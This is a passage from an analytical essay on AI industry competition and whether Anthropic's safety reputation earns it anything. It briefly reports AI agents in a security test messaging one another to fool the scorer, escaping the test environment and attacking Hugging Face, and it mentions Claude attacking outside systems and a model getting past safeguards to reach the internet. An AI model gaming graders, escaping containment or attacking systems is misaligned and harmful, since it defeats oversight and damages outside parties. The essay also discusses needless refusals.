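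OpenAI's low cheating rates may be a response to its own security failures rather than to competition. In July about 1,200 of its agents, which should have been isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Faisal recounts that OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Having to explain this in public gave OpenAI an obvious reason to reduce cheating, with or without a competitor. In December Kolter said he hoped Gray Swan's tracker would start a "race to the top", but the tracker's best scores came from models that OpenAI had finished before the tracker was published.

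One would expect competition from a careless developer to hurt most over refusals, because customers notice them every day. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which could mean that its filters had become looser or more accurate. Either change would reduce needless refusals, but looser filters would also allow more dangerous answers, so a test has to score both to tell which change occurred. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does this. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

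### Promises that did not hold

The commitments that leaders have given up are mostly promises about future models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger thresholds, and that some cited their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this to mean that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

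Leaders may drop their promises to pause before anything else, because a safeguard on a current model protects the company from an embarrassing incident next month, while a pause protects everyone from a danger that may be years away and could make the company lose its position. Careless rivals would then matter most when a danger that calls for a pause arrives, which nobody has yet observed. Alternatively, the leaders may never have intended to pause, and competitors gave them a respectable excuse. The record so far is consistent with either explanation.

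In military work, leaders have moved furthest towards the position of companies with failing grades. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military use and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence contracts. The order of events fits the claim that leaders follow the least careful developer, but governments were also offering a great deal of money, which would have tempted the leaders even if xAI had never existed.

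A dispute in early 2026 shows that a leading developer can lose business to another leader over a safety rule, even without a reckless newcomer in the market. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, Axios reports, OpenAI, which has the second-best grade in the index, announced a deal to provide the department with models for classified networks. Anthropic kept its restrictions. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its terms left wide room for military use.

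### When a government sets the date

Release dates have been harder to interpret since mid-2026, because the US government now has a say in them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Before that, the government had asked it to limit the model to "trusted partners" while officials assessed what it could do, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic had already received a similar directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI accepted the delay while its rivals xAI and Meta were releasing new models. But it didn't choose the delay, so the delay doesn't show how long OpenAI would have waited on its own.

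The arrangement has since become more formal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe a Senate bill that would require government approval before an advanced model is released. They say the bill would in effect make the administration's current practice law.

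Requiring approval before release makes American developers' launches depend less on their rivals' launches. If xAI also has to wait for officials, it gains less by skipping its own tests, and OpenAI has less reason to rush out a release in response. But a Chinese company can publish its weights from abroad without waiting. If Z.ai or Moonshot released a model as capable as the American leaders' while theirs were awaiting approval, the leaders would probably complain to the US government about careless rivals and ask it to shorten the wait.

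## What a safety reputation has cost and earned Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to compete on safety for longer than any other frontier developer, so it is the best available case for judging whether caution benefits a developer. Its record is hard to interpret because most of its careful decisions also had a motive other than safety, and because it sells some of the best models on the market, which may attract customers, recruits and investors whatever they think of its safety work.

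### The Claude that Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic made Claude available to customers in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

No law or regulator required this delay, which makes it one of the company's clearer sacrifices. Without it, Anthropic's chatbot might have become the one most people try first, instead of ChatGPT. But Anthropic was then a small research company without a product, and a launch in mid-2022 might have drawn far less attention than ChatGPT's did. Nobody can convincingly estimate the lost sales.

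### The nine decisions on Amodei's list

In October 2026, a draft AI law that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Critics, including Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, objected that it would override parts of state law. On 21 October, Amodei replied to Calvin on X with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports the exchange, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through both men's arguments. The last column of the table gives other possible motives for the same decisions, most of them inferred from Anthropic's position in the market.

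| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Backing California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political hostility when regulation was unpopular | The laws hold rivals to things Anthropic already did |
| Strict biology safeguards | Needless refusals, which rivals mention to customers | Liability and public anger if Claude helped make a weapon |
| Holding back Mythos-class models | Much of a lead of several months | Scarce computing power, government concern |
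| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Money promised to support its proposals | A say in rules that Anthropic will have to follow |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A federal ban and a long court case | Standing with staff and the public |
| Supporting export controls on AI chips | Friction with chipmakers that want to sell to China | Chinese competitors get fewer chips |
| Refusing customers under Chinese control | Lost sales | Chinese developers find it harder to copy Claude |
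| Publishing long reports on models and risks | Staff time and embarrassing findings | New laws require some of this anyway |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A smaller share for existing owners | Goodwill just before a stock market listing |

Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz does not think any of them was a scheme, and he accepts that the costs were substantial. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them not visible to the public, compelled Anthropic to act as it did.

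The biology safeguards are the best example on the list of a company accepting a commercial disadvantage to protect the public. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this to sell against Anthropic. He also says the company has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to use them for weapons. FAR.AI's tests support the claim that the safeguards are strong. The commercial disadvantage also seems real, since Anthropic later advertised that the safeguards would intervene far less often in its newer models.

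When Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would not sell to Chinese-controlled companies, one of its executives told the Financial Times that the rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so the expected loss was a few per cent. In return, the rule made it harder for some competitors to train their own models on Claude's answers.

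Support for state laws is harder to classify. Amodei says that backing SB 53 was politically dangerous at the time and that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In the undercutting example, however, a careful incumbent needs a legal minimum because it raises a careless rival's costs. The leaked draft also suggests that Anthropic's support for state rules had limits. The stock contribution may be worth more than anything else on the list, but it doesn't make any model safer.

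Calvin also had a list of nine items, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, the withdrawal of the promise to pause, and a letter to Congress that blamed a faulty configuration for incidents in which Claude attacked outside systems. Amodei called some of these ordinary business, defended others as necessary flexibility, and agreed that the letter, the leaked bill and one public comment could have gone better. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make real sacrifices and still do dangerous things.

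### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic risked a contract worth at most $200 million, a small sum for the company by 2026, when it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government did much more than cancel the contract. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

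Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company has told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay buying, decide against it or demand extra protection in their contracts.

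Anthropic's reputation for refusing some uses can put off businesses that are attracted by its reliability. A defence supplier, for example, may admire Anthropic's position but still avoid Claude because it cannot risk losing its government work.

Consumers reacted differently, and within days Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people will reward a developer for a principled stand that is more about harm to other people than about product quality. But the chart ranks recent downloads of a free app, so it doesn't measure how many people kept using Claude or paid for it. Some of them were probably protesting against OpenAI, which had taken the Pentagon's business. Americans who feared domestic surveillance were also partly concerned about harm to themselves.

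The government stayed interested in what Anthropic could build, and even a hostile customer may come back if a model is good enough. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testing of Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in secret government systems.

### What the Mythos delay gave up

Mythos is Anthropic's name for a class of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The delay in releasing them is the easiest of the nine decisions to check, because other organisations tested the models and the dates are public. The details below come from Constantin, Anthropic's announcements and reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

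| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has its first Mythos-class models |
| Early April | About 50 partners receive Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws |
| 30 April | The institute's finding appears that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, is about as capable at cyberattacks |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
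| June | Mythos-class models go on general release with stronger safeguards |
| October | Anthropic says that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting flaws |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The dates support his claim. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, although the network had no active defences. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out at the time that anyone could already use GPT-5.5, but not Mythos.

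So Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity lasted from February until some time in April, two or three months at most. If it had released its model in mid-March, after ordinary testing, it would have been the only company selling such a model to the public for about a month. Instead, OpenAI had the general market to itself for at least a month. Anthropic gave up its whole commercial lead in cybersecurity, though it may have kept an advantage in other kinds of work.

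Even that lead may have been narrower than it looked. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more guidance from its user.

Any damage to Anthropic's sales is hard to see. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) appeared alongside a report of $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply about $4.8 billion for January to March and $11.6 billion for April to June. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, when Anthropic was keeping its best model, Mythos, from most customers. It might have grown even faster with Mythos on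 sale, but the delay clearly did not prevent rapid growth.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the partners' work, reports that they and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks, or roughly 200 per partner. The difficulty then became checking, reporting and repairing the flaws, which people could not do as fast as the model found new ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a wider programme in June.

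The partners had the model to themselves for only about three weeks before the institute's finding on GPT-5.5 appeared. They therefore did much of their searching for flaws when outsiders could already buy a comparable tool, though one with OpenAI's safeguards. Until a defender repairs a flaw, an attacker who also finds it can exploit it.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures six months later, in October, which people in the field called "Black October". Lambert's best guess is that work to patch the internet has sped up behind the scenes, and a disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw before an attacker did. But the disclosures also suggest that much of the world's software was still exposed after a few months of restricted access. Nobody knows how much worse October would have been if Mythos had gone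 on sale in the spring.

Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company admits having underestimated how much computing power it would need. A shortage would make it hard for a developer to offer its largest model to everyone, although the admission doesn't mention Mythos. Working with companies that run important software also gave Anthropic a striking demonstration to show future customers. Government concern may have contributed too, since the US government later ordered limits on two of Anthropic's other models.

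These events don't fit either claim about entry very well. OpenAI didn't limit GPT-5.5 to selected partners, which it would also have done if Anthropic's example had raised its standards. Anthropic waited until June to release Mythos and added safeguards first. If it had been matching its less restrictive rival, it would have released the model in early May to stop losing customers. OpenAI did limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners for a time, but it did so because the government asked it to.

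Such restraint can matter for months. By October, eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could do nearly the same damage.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's stock market filing, called an S-1, became public on 26 October 2026, five days after Amodei's list. An S-1 has to describe anything that might lose investors money. Companies have strong legal reasons to mention every danger they can think of, so a warning in an S-1 is weak evidence of how likely or costly the danger is. But The State of AI, an online publication, points out that a statement in a prospectus carries legal liability, whereas Anthropic's earlier talk of catastrophe had helped it stand out from competitors at little risk.

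Anthropic's section on risks was 69,800 words long, more than four times as long as Meta's had been. In it, Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It also said that its success depended on having the best models, and that their abilities might "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures.

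The prospectus quantifies one way that safety work has set Anthropic back. EconoTimes reports that the company delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. Stolen weights would endanger the public but also help a competitor, so a company with no interest in safety might have made the same choice.

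Time constrains Anthropic more than money does, because it can't recover a lost month. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it can afford safety researchers and the computing power they need.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He summarizes it as telling investors that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone and would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Amodei stressed Anthropic's sacrifices to a critic, while the company stressed to investors that it would keep up. Both accounts may be honest, since each audience wanted reassurance about a different thing.

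A month later Anthropic went somewhat further than that reading suggests. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company postponed training its next model until at least January, probably extending the delay in the prospectus. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. That wait is short, but Anthropic volunteered for it before any rival had agreed to do the same.

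### Whether investors minded

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to value the stock less. Strong demand outweighed any such discount. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in November, in the largest public offering ever. The shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that the company was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of the day.

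Private investors had been just as keen on Anthropic while Mythos was off the market. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reports that the company was valued at $965 billion in May, above OpenAI's $852 billion.

These prices show that a reputation for caution does not frighten investors away, but not that investors pay extra for it, because revenue growing this fast would explain the demand by itself. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* gives a better idea of how an investor might think about safety. It treats a misbehaving model as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. Its analyst expects Anthropic to say more about the problem than most AI companies, since its brand depends on safety. On this view, the reputation is a bond of the kind Klein and Leffler described, which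 Anthropic would forfeit if it had a serious accident.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is not surprising, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it shows that shareholders will notice harm to third parties when it leads to a lawsuit, a ban or lost sales.

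The harder test will come when safety and revenue openly conflict. Amodei admitted in February that the company struggled to balance the two (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Sharma (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*) asks whether the people with authority to pause a release would still use it after the company had missed a revenue target. Critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). The founders keep most of the control, which protects them from pressure by impatient shareholders but not by employees whose wealth depends on the share price.

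A pause also costs more as a company grows. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it first promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and that it dropped the promise in February 2026.

### Recruits who came for the safety work

Outside figures are consistent with Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits, but they don't prove it. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. But Google DeepMind kept 78%, and it has never made safety as central to its appeal as Anthropic has. People also tend to stay at a company whose shares are rising as fast as Anthropic's.

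Disappointing safety-minded recruits can hurt a company. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were advancing. Huamani writes that the resignation started an industry-wide discussion about the speed of AI development. A company that hires people for their concern about AI also hires its most credible critics, which gives it a reason to behave well that a low-safety entrant lacks.

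One resignation is little evidence of how the rest of the staff feel, but it complicates Amodei's account of how recruits influence rival companies. If recruits conclude that Anthropic is no better than its rivals, they will send those rivals a different message.

### Why businesses buy Claude

Business customers provide most of Anthropic's income, so they matter most to the question of a safety premium. The focus on safety that Fortune credits may have helped to win them, but the pattern of sales points at least as strongly to Claude's ability to write code. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Claude had 32% of businesses' use of language models and OpenAI 25%. For coding, the figures were 42% and 21%. If safety were the main attraction, one would expect Claude's lead to be largest in banks and hospitals, where a bad answer does the most harm, but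 it was largest in coding, the task Claude was best at.

The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of what happens when safety reputation favours one developer and model quality favours another. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July should have sent worried customers to Anthropic, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI and others. He attributes this mainly to the quality of the models in practical use, since people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Customers' concerns about Anthropic's data retention may also have contributed.

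This test is crude because large companies take months to change suppliers and the details of the attack came out later. Anthropic's 45% growth in three months was also slow only by its own standards. Still, a large safety premium should have had some effect on those results, and none is visible.

People can support AI safety rules without being willing to pay more for a safer product. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and such rules would bind every company, unlike one customer's choice of a safer product. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic gains almost nothing by paying more for Claude, because the pathogen could come from a user of any other model. That person can sensibly vote for regulation and buy the cheapest chatbot. Zou's survey found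 a clear willingness to pay only for privacy, which protects the buyer.

The evidence suggests that a reputation for safety gives Anthropic a real but fairly small commercial advantage, mostly limited to dangers that customers expect to face themselves. It probably helps win a contract when two models are about equally capable, but it does not make up for a worse model. The main exception is the rush to download Claude after the Pentagon dispute. That followed a public quarrel with the president over a question anyone could understand, which drew a kind of attention that a stricter biology filter never gets.

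Anthropic can keep that filter even if no customer likes it, because it can pay for it with what it earns from writing code, as long as it stays ahead there. Jack Clark bet that safer technology would make more money, but this protection of outsiders depends on Anthropic's commercial success in coding. If a rival built a better coding model and charged less for it, Anthropic would lose coding income, and the safeguards its customers do not value would be among the easiest costs to cut.

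## Testimony on whether Anthropic's entry sped up the race

Anthropic sells some of the best models on the market, which pays for its less popular safeguards and gives it much of its influence over other developers. To keep that revenue and influence, it has to keep building better models, and each improvement gives OpenAI and Google another reason to hurry. The main objection to safety-differentiated entry is that a company trying to make the race safer adds a strong competitor to it by reaching the frontier. Rivals could ignore the company if it stayed far behind.

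Economic theory gives the objection some support. In Gan's model, a third lab increases the pressure on the other two to move fast, and Jensen and colleagues found that helping a somewhat more careful competitor often makes a race more dangerous. But these models cannot show how much Anthropic changed the race. The evidence on this question is mostly testimony from former employees, campaigners, commentators and Amodei, nearly all of it from the second half of 2026.

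### From near the frontier to the front

In 2022 Amodei wanted Anthropic to stay close to the state of the art without racing ahead. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3, which by some measures put it in front, and this is hard to reconcile with that policy. By February 2026 Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models and, by Amodei's account, a lead of several months.

The company's reasoning changed along with its position. After the White House accord in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". In the October reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei made a weaker claim, that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company exerting them is at the frontier. His November essay took a milder view, that a company behind the leader can still pull others up, but less powerfully.

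If Anthropic would keep most of its influence in second or third place, it could slow down and still do most of what it was founded to do. Otherwise, its strategy commits it to racing for the lead indefinitely. The best-documented case of imitation favours the view that most of the influence would survive. Three months before Claude 3 came out, OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, although governments were also asking for such documents. OpenAI's much faster answer to the pledge on outside evaluators, in September 2026, fits Amodei's October claim better, since Anthropic was by then a far stronger competitor.

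### How trusting only Anthropic justifies speed

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a team responsible for internal research infrastructure. He left around August 2026, partly because he had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He explains why in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), first published on 26 November and updated on 1 December.

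Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he sees that sincerity as the source of the problem. People who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so a safety rule that might lose it the lead starts to look irresponsible. He says the bar seemed very high for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually, he says, it came to consider it desirable to make progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

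One of Zarkesh's examples is zero data retention, which means an AI company keeps no record of a business customer's requests. Anthropic decided to stop offering it, then reversed the decision. Zarkesh counts this as a case of competition weakening a safety policy. Stored requests presumably make misuse easier to detect, but customers want privacy, as Zou's survey of AI users also found. If Zarkesh is right about the motive, Anthropic gave up some protection for everyone else to satisfy customers who wanted privacy.

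According to the letter, Anthropic sped up the race in three ways. It advanced the frontier, Chinese developers learned from its models through distillation (training one model on another's answers), and it put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. As a former research manager, Zarkesh is a good witness to the first and to how his colleagues justified it. Whether the other two sped up the race depends on what other companies would have done without Anthropic. Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, and OpenAI and Google were already under pressure from each other.

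Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. The company justifies its speed by saying that it can't trust others to lead, which gives it a motive to keep distrusting them. This is plausible, and it adds to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms that would both prefer to stop may keep racing if each suspects that the other never will. Their model takes trust as given, while Zarkesh describes a company that would be uncomfortable trusting its rivals more, because much of its work would then be harder to defend.

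His main example of a better approach is OpenAI's release in November of data on its models' pretraining loss, which he calls "a true olive branch". He concedes that OpenAI may favour a limit based on pretraining loss out of self-interest, and that the loss is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports that the former researcher wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly, and that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

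Amodei's published plans are more cooperative than the letter might suggest. He calls for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety. In the November essay, he also welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. But the same plan keeps controls on chip exports to China, and the Chinese government may not be eager to make safety agreements with people who want to limit its computing power.

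Zarkesh says he didn't see how much of his reasoning was motivated until he left and had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. Those conversations probably taught him things about OpenAI and Google that he could not have learned at Anthropic. They could also have given him new biases, since a rival's employees have their own reasons to describe their company as well-meaning.

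A similar diagnosis comes from outside the company. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in June, sympathizes with cynics who call the company's warnings marketing, noting that Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, then released a version with guardrails two months later. Yet a passage quoted in Molly White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* suggests that the company's safety justifications work because it truly believes nobody else is worried enough, and that this belief excuses one decision after another. The agreement between an insider and an outsider makes this account of Anthropic's thinking more credible, but it doesn't show whether the company is wrong about its rivals.

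### Nine actions that Calvin finds hard to reconcile

Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI safety campaign group Encode AI, listed nine actions, and Amodei responded with a list of nine commercially costly decisions. Amodei also called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin was asking what Anthropic even is.

Four of the actions concern speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and Claude now "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before the call to pace the frontier. That is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, because a company can't break a promise it hasn't yet made, but it does little to address the acceleration objection, which is to the ordinary business of a frontier developer.

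Anthropic also made two changes to its own rules. Version 3 of the RSP dropped the promise to pause, and Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for its legal duties. Calvin says that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its safety policy with a weaker compliance document, and that the document contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. This gap matters for speed because a model that accelerates AI research does so inside the company before any customer can buy it. Amodei defended both changes as necessary flexibility.

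The remaining three are the letter to Congress about Claude's attacks on outside systems, the comment about second place, and the leaked draft bill. Amodei accepted responsibility for these but argued that a company making so many decisions will sometimes get one wrong.

He also said that the costly decisions on his own list far outweighed Calvin's. Those decisions show that Anthropic will give up sales and part of a lead, but none directly slowed its own research. Even during the four-month wait before the general release of Mythos, which postponed sales, the company could keep using the models itself. Anthropic came closer to answering Calvin in November, when it postponed training its next model and, according to Zarkesh, moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

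### Whether Anthropic's rules keep rivals out

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It also says Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed the statement.

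Some people on the list have no obvious commercial stake, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Others run or founded AI companies. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The list includes people who want AI to slow down, such as Max Tegmark, and also Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting it to speed up. The coalition is impressively broad, but its members may not agree on what is wrong with the regulation that Anthropic supports.

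"Self-serving" could mean two nearly opposite things here. One is that Anthropic wants strict rules because they would hurt its competitors. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model implies that holding newcomers to an incumbent's safety standard protects the incumbent. Anthropic would also gain from rules that require practices it has already paid for. But the state laws it has supported, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are poorly suited to shutting out small companies because they apply only to developers with large revenues. Backing SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular would also have been a risky way to gain an advantage. Both laws still cover large rivals such as xAI, but a company can sincerely support a rule that also helps it.

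The other meaning is that Anthropic wants weak rules for itself. This was the main complaint about its draft federal bill, which would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, responds to a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said Anthropic supports overriding state law only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and promised to make clearer how much power states would keep. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near such a standard.

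They also disagreed about how to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He took Anthropic's position as a sign that it was putting its business interests first. But a high burden of proof would protect every developer, including careless ones, so this part of the bill would be a poor way for Anthropic to exclude rivals, if that was its aim.

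Amodei's later proposal for legal limits on the speed of AI development is harder to call self-serving, because a limit on the most advanced models would restrain the leaders first and give others time to catch up. It could still protect Anthropic if it slowed all developers equally and so preserved their current ranking.

The signatories also say that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its safety pledges. "Quietly" is wrong for the most important change, since the company published version 3.0 of the RSP with a long explanation of why it was giving up the old promise. The charge is fairer for some of the smaller revisions, such as the narrower security standard that Anthropic adopted eight days before releasing a model under it.

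### Whether its leaders act as if the danger were real

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a moral objection that would apply even if Anthropic had not sped up the race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares 2026), he notes that leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They defend building them by arguing that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure whether that is moral, but he is confident that anyone who takes on such a task has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race.

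Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders fail this test, and cites a September television interview as an example. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned to the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation and said Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Soares says the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

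One evasive answer is weak evidence of what a person believes, and Amodei had already tried to change the circumstances by calling for governments to help control the pace of AI. Whether that is enough depends on how large the danger is, and Amodei and Soares disagree sharply about this. In the November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Soares has argued for years that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. Mowshowitz describes the disagreement more neutrally, saying that Anthropic looks great if competence and care can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that. In the harder case, a careful company at the frontier speeds up AI development and provides little protection.

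Coxon is a valuable witness because he has worked at both companies he compares. In his resignation note, reproduced by Revkin (2026) in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he writes that he spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic and that "Neither company is acting responsibly". If he is right, Anthropic's example has not produced the difference in conduct that many of its recruits expect. But he doesn't say in the note which company is pushing the other to go faster. Lawson (2026) reports in *Former Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Race Could Become 'Uncontrollable'* that Joe Benton, who did safety research at Anthropic, left because he thought AI development was outpacing work on safety and transparency.

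People who resign in protest are a small and unrepresentative group, and those who leave contentedly have little reason to write open letters. The reaction of staff who stayed at Anthropic is therefore more informative than the resignation itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key members of staff who still worked there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, even though they had jobs and probably stock to lose. Their endorsement shows that some people who stayed share the worry, though someone can believe that the whole industry is going too fast and still think Anthropic makes it safer.

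### A lead that may be too short to use

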